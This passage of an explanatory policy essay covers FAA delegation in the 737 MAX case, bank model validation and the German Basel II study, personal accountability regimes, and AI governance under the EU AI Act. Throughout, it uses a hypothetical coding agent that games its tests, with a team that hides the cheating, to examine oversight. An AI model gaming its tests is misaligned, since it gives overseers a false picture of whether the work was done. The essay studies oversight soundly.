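The main outside inquiry was the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate (AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019)). Insurance Journal (2019) also reports that the agency had assigned too few specialists to the new design,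 and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed. Its test pilots and engineers had heard about different parts of the system, but few people knew about all of it, and the agency left much of the approval to Boeing's own staff. The FAA could question an unfamiliar method by writing an issue paper, and the panel thought the agency's technical staff would probably have written one about the new use of the stabiliser if they had known the details.

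Boeing had reasons to play down how new MCAS was. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record employees' concern that presenting it as a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

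The US House transportation committee's September 2020 report blamed faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, but its conclusions, as Business Jet Traveler describes them, are close to the international panel's, including criticism of Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would respond.

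An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department had been less critical in January 2020. It considered delegation sound in principle, and did not think that certifying the 737 MAX as a wholly new aircraft would necessarily have made it safer. This is partly persuasive, since an FAA engineer with incomplete documents could also have approved MCAS. But delegation gave the review to Boeing employees who had better information than the FAA, and House investigators found that some of them knew about the ten-second simulator result and never told the agency.

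### Aviation reforms

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a high nose, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the column. The FAA's summary of its review lists MCAS's earlier reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The agency also had an independent team of aircraft safety, system and flight test experts evaluate the redesign.

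In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each person a manufacturer chooses to represent it, and can fine supervisors who interfere with them. The agency also may not delegate findings about a critical new feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave, which would have included the four-second response.

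Legal protection has not made employees independent. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the management of employees who represent the FAA, making interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. A separate 2024 FAA rule gives existing manufacturers until 2027 to set up safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards.

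The FAA still delegates some approval work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority until 2028. That autumn it let Boeing's staff resume signing off some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternate weeks with government inspectors.

It is too early to tell whether the reforms have made designs safer. Fatal crashes of large passenger jets, like offshore disasters, are so rare that a few years without one would not show that the reforms worked. Airline travel had become extremely safe under a system that relied heavily on delegation, which is a reason to repair delegation rather than abolish it.

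### How American banks validate a model

Banks use statistical models to set interest rates, value investments and estimate losses. A bank using a bad model can lose a lot of money before anyone notices. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued guidance, usually known as SR 11-7, on this danger.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) centres on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on the model's approval, competence if they cannot follow the mathematics, and influence if a manager can ignore their objections.

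A model should generally be validated by people who did not build it, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some of the testing, but an independent person must review that work critically. The documentation should be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and what it assumes.

Suppose a bank has a model that estimates how likely small businesses are to default. Its validators would do three kinds of work.

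Reviewers would first assess the method's conceptual soundness by asking why the developers chose it and its variables, and what evidence supports the choice. The developers' judgement should be consistent with published research and sound industry practice. This is the part of the guidance closest to a duty to justify a method.

Once the bank starts using the model, validators monitor whether loan officers use it as intended and whether customers or markets have changed. If the bank built the model with data on restaurants and shops and now applies it to software companies, validators have to establish that it is valid for those companies. They may also compare its estimates with those of another model.

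Finally, they compare the model's predictions with what happened in a period whose data the developers did not use to build it. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default in a year and 4% did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it. The guidance recommends reviewing each model at least once a year, including in good times, when loss estimates easily become too optimistic.

The coding team could divide the work the same way. A colleague from another group would question why the team rewards the agent for passing tests, someone would keep reading the agent's records after release, and the team would compare the rate of cheating it predicted with the rate it found.

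JPMorgan's validators were formally independent, but in January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out, they approved a flawed model for estimating how much a large trading portfolio might lose on a bad day. The new model halved the estimate, from $132 million to $66 million, when the portfolio's risk had pushed the bank over a limit. The bank's inquiry later found that the validators had required little testing against past results and may have hurried under pressure. The model ran on spreadsheets, one of which contained an arithmetic error that lowered the estimate. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year.

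### What replaced the guidance in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a narrower and less binding text. The new text keeps much of the earlier vocabulary, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still includes conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and effective challenge as part of sound practice.

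According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance will be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. A validator who objects to a model can therefore no longer warn managers that examiners will criticise the bank just for ignoring the guidance. Serge Taylor thought environmental specialists in American agencies gained influence from that kind of outside threat. Banks still have their own reasons to want accurate models, but these are weakest when an inaccurate model is profitable.

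The guidance also excludes generative AI (systems that write text or code) and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers more conventional machine-learning models, such as one that scores loan applications. The agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for examiners. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. Like DO-178C, the framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

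*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the framework creates no expectations or requirements for banks. Under the framework, a bank may document what an agent is for, what it may access and when a person must step in. Some principles from the model guidance "may be instructive", and the bank may adapt how often and how independently it reviews a system that changes quickly. But a bank would not breach the framework if it gave no independent reviewer the power to block an agent.

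In practice, examiners have added questions about AI governance, suppliers and emergency shut-offs to routine examinations (Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*). Some politicians want firmer duties. State attorneys general have urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies on agentic AI (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

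### Approved models in German banks

The best evidence on whether approval stops firms from skewing their models comes from Germany, where the banking supervisor had to approve certain models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used the German central bank's records of large corporate loans from 2008 to 2012.

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. Under the older rules, a bank needed the same capital for almost any unsecured corporate loan, however risky the borrower. The international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then set the capital requirement, which was lower for borrowers less likely to default.

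To get approval, a bank had to show that it had already used a model internally for at least three years and that the model suited its loans. Supervisors examined the models one portfolio at a time and held back those that did not satisfy them. Once they approved a model, the bank could not move individual loans in or out of the portfolio. It had to validate the model every year and adjust it if defaults did not match the estimates. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied to use the new approach, and most of those were very large.

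Because approval took years, the same bank had some loans under approved models and others under models still awaiting approval. It reported default probabilities for both, but only the estimates from approved models affected its capital requirements. Behn and colleagues used the loans under unapproved models as a comparison group.

| | Approved model | Awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
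| Borrowers who actually defaulted | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults only where a low estimate saved them capital. They also charged more interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. The interest rate evidence is weaker than the default figures because Behn and colleagues had to infer rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

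To rule out differences between the two groups of borrowers as the explanation, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from two banks, one with an approved model for that loan and one still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. In the same year, estimates from approved models were 22% to 29% lower than those from models awaiting approval.

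For a typical borrower with an estimated default probability of 0.38%, a bank needed €519,000 of capital for an unsecured loan of €10 million. If the estimate was 22% too low, the true probability was about 0.49%, and the bank should have had €585,000, which is €66,000 more.

#### Where the incentive was strongest

The capital formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small reduction in a low risk estimate saves more capital than a reduction of the same size in a high one. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under approved models into four equal groups by estimated risk.

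| Estimated probability of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital required per €100 lent | Capital if estimates had matched defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Part of this pattern would appear even if banks had built their models honestly, because sorting loans by their estimates puts accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But accidental overestimates should likewise collect in the highest group and leave defaults below the estimates there, yet defaults exceeded the estimates in that group too. Across all four groups, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if their estimates had matched actual defaults.

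Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates for the same company in the same year, as did banks that depended more on lending for their income. Among banks with approved models, however, the larger ones understated default risk less, which fits this explanation less well. Behn and colleagues suggest that large banks may have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

#### How the estimates got past the supervisor

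When an existing loan moved to an approved model, the bank's estimate of the borrower's default risk hardly changed. A sudden drop would have been easy for a supervisor to spot. The underestimation was worse for new loans. In 2010, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before.

Some of the information that goes into banks' models requires judgement, such as the quality of a company's management. Behn and colleagues think banks may have stopped recording unfavourable judgements of this kind once these began to raise the amount of capital the banks had to hold. The information could therefore get worse without any change to the model the supervisor had approved.

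This could have happened without anyone intending it. A bank tends to win the customers whom its model rates more favourably than other banks' models do, because it can offer them better terms. Its new loans will therefore include many that the model has misjudged. Behn and colleagues accept that this selection effect may have occurred, though they think the higher interest rates show that banks were aware of the risk. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. They also considered whether strict rules had stopped banks from correcting bad models, but capital requirements were lower and losses higher where banks had more freedom over their estimates.

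The problem was hard to detect because supervisors did not see interest rates and checked hundreds of models one at a time. In a portfolio of 1,000 loans with the average figures above, the model predicts 18 defaults and 26 happen. Chance alone would often move the number by about four in either direction, and by more in a recession, so a bank could plausibly blame a bad year. Across the study's 238,000 yearly loan records, the same gap amounts to almost 2,000 more defaults than predicted, which is far harder to explain away.

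Approval did select for models that were better than those still awaiting approval at telling which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers well and still set every probability of default too low, and supervisors impressed by the ranking might have paid less attention to whether the probabilities were accurate.

### Depending on the builder

Boeing and the German banks each supplied a judgement that determined how much the rules would cost them. Classifying an MCAS failure as major let Boeing use one sensor, and a low default estimate let a bank lend with less capital. Both had strong commercial reasons to prefer these judgements. Boeing's reviewers did not have the simulator result that would have shown the classification was wrong, and the banks' reviewers did not have the interest rates that would have shown the estimates were too low.

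More reviewers might help, and the FAA clearly had too few for the 737 MAX. The European Central Bank, which now supervises many of the German banks in the study, used about 100 staff for more than 200 on-site reviews of banks' models from 2017. Behn and colleagues doubt that more reviewers would be enough, or that supervisors would do much better by writing the models themselves, because banks would adapt to any model that determined their capital.

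Reviewers can do more with evidence the builder does not control. A bank supervisor can compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower, as Behn and colleagues did. An aviation regulator can put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, fail a sensor without warning, and time their responses. A reviewer of the coding agent could write tests the team has never seen, but would still need the company's permission to run them, as would any outside auditor of an AI company.

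Regulators can also limit how much a builder gains when its model gives a favourable answer. The current international banking rules, Basel III, set minimum default probabilities that banks must use. They also stop a bank from using its models to cut its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The European Union began phasing in that limit in 2025. A supervisor can enforce the limit without knowing which models are wrong, but it also makes a bank with accurate models and very safe borrowers hold more capital than it needs.

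## Does making a named person answerable change engineering decisions?

Holding a named person answerable probably makes some people more careful, and it gives a regulator someone to question. There is little evidence that it makes engineering safer, and people who fear punishment tend to report fewer mistakes.

Making one person answerable for a whole system is appealing because it gives that person a reason to ask what everyone else knows. This matters because knowledge in organisations is often scattered, as the FAA's knowledge of MCAS was.

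### Sealing a design

American states license professional engineers, who usually need a degree, several years of experience and two exams. The licensed engineer in charge of a building's structure stamps the drawings with a personal seal, and local officials generally will not issue a permit without one. The seal means the engineer did the work or directly supervised it. A state board can reprimand engineers for careless work, or suspend or revoke their licences.

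The best-known disciplinary case followed the collapse of two lobby walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, on 17 July 1981, which killed 114 people. In the original design, both walkways hung from long steel rods that ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one. The steel fabricator proposed using two sets of shorter rods, which were easier to make, and hanging the lower walkway from the beams of the upper one. This doubled the load on the connections under the upper walkway, which then had to carry both walkways.

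The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, found that even the original connections would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. The fabricator's change doubled the load on the connections, which left them with about 30% of the required strength. The engineering firm approved the change and had not calculated the strength of either version. Its president, Jack Gillum, had sealed the structural drawings.

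Gillum and the project engineer, Daniel Duncan, argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. An administrative judge rejected this argument in 1985 and found both men grossly negligent. The state board revoked their licences, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988. Engineers may rely on other people's work, but they remain responsible for a design that carries their seal.

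The seal made it clear who had to answer for the collapse, but it had not led anyone to do the calculation. It also meant that the engineers took the blame, although the hotel's owner had declined to pay for the firm to have a representative on site during construction.

Personal responsibility can also lead an engineer to speak up. In 1978 William LeMessurier realised that diagonal winds might overload the bolted joints of New York's Citicorp tower, whose structure he had designed. He told the owner, and welders strengthened the joints at night, but the public did not learn of the danger until 1995.

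Most American engineers never seal a design. States commonly exempt from licensing engineers who work on their employer's products, so Boeing did not need a licensed engineer to seal the design of MCAS. Many have also exempted utilities. In 2018 a gas company in Massachusetts replaced a main without moving the pressure-sensing lines to the new one. The system wrongly detected low pressure and pushed too much gas into homes, and the resulting fires and explosions killed one person. The National Transportation Safety Board thought that a thorough review with a licensed engineer's approval would probably have caught the omission. Massachusetts then ended the exemption for gas work.

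### Why licensing failed in software

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing the following year, arguing that the field was too immature for a licence to assure the public of anything.

Ten state boards nevertheless supported a national licensing exam for software engineers, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that engineering societies and the Texas board developed the exam. It began in 2013 and ended after April 2019. NCEES, the council that ran it, reported that 81 candidates in total took the first five sittings and that only 19 people registered in April 2018.

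IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, partly blames this on a compulsory first exam in general engineering, for which many competent software engineers had no preparation. They also had little reason to try, since most worked on their employer's products and no official required a seal before a company could release a program.

The computer scientists' objection is still strong for AI. An engineer could have calculated whether the Hyatt's connections were strong enough, so the board could fairly punish Gillum and Duncan for not checking. There is no accepted way to calculate whether a coding agent will game its tests, so a board would have no comparable standard for judging the engineers who trained it.

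### Naming senior bankers

British banks have a form of personal accountability that does not depend on professional exams. A parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures around the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded in 2013 that responsibility had to rest with individuals, because otherwise nobody would be held accountable.

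The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs the Senior Managers Regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. According to the FCA, the regime began in March 2016 with 811 banks, building societies and credit unions, and was extended to insurers in 2018 and about 48,000 other firms in 2019.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime in which a firm needs the regulators' approval before it appoints someone to a senior role. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. The chief operations officer, for example, answers for internal operations and technology. The firm must also make a particular person responsible for certain duties, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing.

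Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to control their part of the business. They may delegate work if they choose the right person and keep checking that person's work. This duty is less strict than the one the Missouri court applied to a sealed design. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators must prove that the responsible manager did not take reasonable steps. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make managers prove that they did.

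A case at the bank TSB comes closest to involving an engineering decision. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The PRA found that he had not made sure TSB properly reassessed whether its main supplier could do the job, and that he had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. A duty to justify a method should raise this kind of question about a supplier, but the fine came five years after the failure.

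#### Few penalties

Such cases are rare. In the regime's early years the FCA opened 64 investigations, which led to one enforcement action (Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*). That was a £642,430 fine in 2018 for Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays (GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*). Staley had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter about a colleague.

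In late 2024 the FCA had 23 open investigations into senior managers. Since the start of 2022 it had closed 28 others with no formal action and two with a fine or public censure. It opened one new case in the first ten months of 2024, compared with 11 in 2023. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) quotes an FCA director on "streamlining our caseload".

Few penalties could mean that managers are behaving well, or that they have little to fear. The PRA says it uses the regime mainly in everyday supervision. In its letters to firms, it increasingly asks which senior manager will fix a problem, and about 70% of its supervisors said in 2019 that the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Investigations can also hurt people who are never penalised. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management* quotes a compliance specialist who warned that long cases can jeopardise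 careers without evidence of wrongdoing.

#### Did managers behave differently?

The PRA's survey found that 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of the firms the PRA regulates. A bigger problem is that managers were telling their own regulator whether its rules had made them behave better. The PRA itself advised caution for this reason.

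An independent survey by the Banking Standards Board is more useful because its respondents were employees. The share who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey had no comparison group, and its membership was changing.

Other figures in the evaluation are less encouraging. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, across roughly 7,850 senior manager posts, and called the numbers modest. It also could not show that the regime had led firms to cut managers' pay more often after something went wrong.

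Better evidence that personal exposure changes decisions comes from *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021), a study of nineteenth-century New England bankers who could lose their own wealth if their bank failed. New laws protected wives' property from husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Banks whose managers married after that date, and so had less to lose, borrowed more and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. However, these bankers became liable automatically when their bank failed, whereas a modern regulator has to prove a fault.

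#### The latest reforms

Britain is now loosening the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) set out plans to help halve the regime's burden on firms. One target is the certification of staff below senior level, whom firms must assess every year. Several respondents said the certificate had become a formality, though firms have an obvious reason to criticise a rule they pay to follow.

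On 22 October the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people. They would also let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulators instead of seeking approval. Senior managers would keep their personal duties. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, but accepts that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* also worry about the notification route. The bill needed for the changes was still in the House of Commons in late November 2026 (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)).

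### What blame does to reporting

An organisation can only correct the mistakes it hears about. Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital nursing units. She expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but they reported more. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, found that staff in units with few reported errors often feared blame. Edmondson concluded that the figures partly measured how willing nurses were to report.

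In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reports by aviation staff confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. Air traffic controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in its first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004).

Most of that increase came from kinds of events that controllers had not reported before. A fairer comparison is the number of reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, which rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number of such events stayed about the same, controllers had previously left roughly two in three unreported. The true number is unlikely to have tripled in a year, though the campaign around the law may also have encouraged reporting.

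Fear of blame can also make people do unnecessary work to protect themselves. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits (Studdert et al.), 93% said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering scans that patients did not need. An AI manager who answers personally for a training run might likewise commission reports to show diligence rather than learn anything. The PRA also found that banks were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment on a reference. Colleagues will hesitate to record a mistake if the record can end someone's career.

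Blame also tends to fall on people with little power. After the 737 MAX crashes, American prosecutors charged only one individual, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. After an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

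The British regime guards against this by deciding in advance which executive is responsible for what. A company could combine that with the Danish approach by protecting engineers who report problems promptly and holding the executive responsible for what happens next. The executive would still have a reason to discourage reports, as the Barclays case suggests, so engineers also need a way to report to someone else.

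### Four responsibilities at an AI company

Companies may follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 of the code requires providers of the most capable models to define and allocate four responsibilities for risk, give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

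The coding agent might not be capable enough for the rule to apply, but its developer could divide the work in the same way.

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | Task for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of research or product | Decide how to train the agent, and manage the risk |
| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Check how often the agent cheats and whether anyone reads its records |
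| Assurance | Head of internal audit, or an outside auditor | Tell the board whether those checks work |
| Oversight | Board committee | Question the executives and follow up problems |

The code bars the executive in charge of support and monitoring from also running research or product development. This separation reduces the kind of conflict of interest that Boeing's FAA representatives faced. But all four people may work for the same company, and a chief executive who wants to launch can overrule or replace most of them.

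The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the commitment, focusing on how to allocate the four responsibilities, which it considers the part most in need of clarification. It bases its interpretation on the text's wording, context and purpose, compares the text with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers priorities and a detailed checklist.

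Commitment 8 is much weaker than the British banking regime. No regulator approves the people who hold the four responsibilities, and they owe no regulator a personal duty to take reasonable steps. It clarifies who is responsible for what without putting those people at much personal risk, which may be sensible if fear stops people reporting problems. It could also produce an impressive organisation chart that nobody follows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a set of criteria for grading companies' safety policies, includes having an executive risk officer, internal audit and a board committee. A grader can find these in a document without learning whether the risk officer has ever stopped anything.

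### Protecting people who speak up

Staff at AI companies may know that a written justification is misleading long before a regulator does. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the practice.

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous training method may be legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how they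 are responding.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover a programmer who noticed that the coding team had hidden its agent's cheating, and it might not cover that type of danger either. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. Under Commitment 8, signs of a healthy risk culture include informing staff of such protections and not retaliating against them.

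### Licences and signatures for AI

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes licensing AI systems, not engineers. Before selling a high-risk system, a company would have to show that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable, and publish at least a summary of its justification. The company would carry the burden of proof, as an offshore operator does.

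In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), law professor Chinmayi Sharma argues for licensing AI engineers. A licence could strengthen the position of an engineer who refuses to approve a training run, because a manager could not give the job to someone unlicensed. That would work only if the law reserved some decisions for licensed engineers, as building law does, and if the profession agreed on what counts as competent work.

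It may be easier to make an executive sign the company's safety claims. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance. A 2002 law already requires American executives to certify their companies' accounts. The first chief executive charged under that law, Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, said his subordinates had deceived him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although 15 of the company's former executives had pleaded guilty in connection with the fraud.

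An AI executive could make the same defence even more easily, since few executives could check a training method themselves. A signature would make the executive more answerable if the statement also named the people who tested the method and recorded any objections they made. The executive could then hardly claim not to have known about those objections.

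## What must AI developers now justify, and to whom?

As of December 2026, the law mostly requires AI developers to show that they have assessed severe risks and that they follow their own safety procedures. The European Union also requires them to write down why they chose their training methods, but they can begin training without a regulator accepting those reasons. OpenAI's internal guidelines go further by letting any one of several senior leaders stop a training run.

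One company may owe several of these duties at once, and meeting one does not meet the others. The coding team could show that its agent is too weak to cause a disaster and that everyone followed the company's safety policy, without explaining why it rewards the agent for passing tests.

### Design choices under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly requires developers to give reasons for their technical choices. The requirement appears in two annexes that list what their technical documentation must contain.

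Annex XI covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies often build into their products. The developer must describe its training methods, the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and what it designed the model to optimise for. It must also explain how it obtained and selected its data.

The coding team would have to write that it trains the agent to pass tests. It might explain that it chose tests because they are automatic and take few resources to run, and that its main assumption is that an agent which passes them has usually repaired the code. Readers can then ask whether the team has checked that assumption.

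The documentation form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends only about 200 words for explaining how and why the developer made its key design choices. That is enough to defend tests in general terms, but not to cover the known ways of gaming them.

Developers keep this documentation themselves and hand it over if the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks. Nobody outside the company has to read it before training or release. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to write it unless their models are among the most capable.

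A company that adapts someone else's model may also fall outside the duty. The Commission's guidelines generally treat it as the developer of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power the original took. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁴, which is far more than most such projects need. Even then, it would have to document only its own changes.

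#### High-risk systems

Annex IV, which covers high-risk AI systems, is more demanding than Annex XI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of such systems, including software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps control critical infrastructure. As in Annex XI, the provider must give the rationale and assumptions behind key design choices. It must also explain any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements, explain why its performance measures suit the system, and include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible.

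The provider has to finish this documentation before it sells the system. But for most uses on the Act's list, the provider checks its own compliance. Independent assessors mainly assess some biometric systems, and products that already needed an outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

None of this applies yet. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. A coding agent for ordinary software isn't on the list, so the team would come under Annex IV only if the company sold the agent for a listed purpose.

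From December 2027, some organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have a separate duty to assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for these assessments, which organisations must complete before deploying a system. A hospital or local council could fill in the template without knowing how the developer trained the model.

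### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

The EU places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. It is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it when it appeared in 2025, but a company that does not sign has to show that it complies in some other way. Signatories write a safety framework describing how they will manage systemic risk in general and, under Commitment 8, who is responsible for it. They also send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it.

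In the model report, the developer only has to describe how it trained the model, but it has to justify its conclusion that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also describe its safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to go ahead.

That is close to a safety case, since the developer commits to a conclusion and gives evidence for it. But an offshore operator can't operate until the regulator accepts its argument, while an AI developer only has to send its argument to the AI Office. If the office doubts the argument, it has to start asking questions about a model that people are already using.

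#### One company's version

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets the EU code and California's law. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For the risks other than manipulation, it sorts models into tiers by what they can do. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory.

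Before release, OpenAI runs tests to see whether a model may have reached a new tier. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find ways to get it to do more. It has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, it documents why. Every six months, it considers whether to update the report on its most capable models.

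Much of this depends on OpenAI, which makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a threshold and "may" consult outside experts. Its tiers for loss of control, except those on AI self-improvement, are also exploratory and could change substantially.

The tiers also determine what the company has to argue about. For loss of control, an agent that reliably completes well-defined coding tasks is in the lowest tier, and one that can hide flaws in software so well that experts miss them is in the middle tier. A weak agent that games its tests would stay in the lowest tier, although the gaming might be a warning about what a stronger agent would do after the same training. The team could therefore soundly justify the present risk while barely mentioning the reward.

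### The AI Office begins asking questions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

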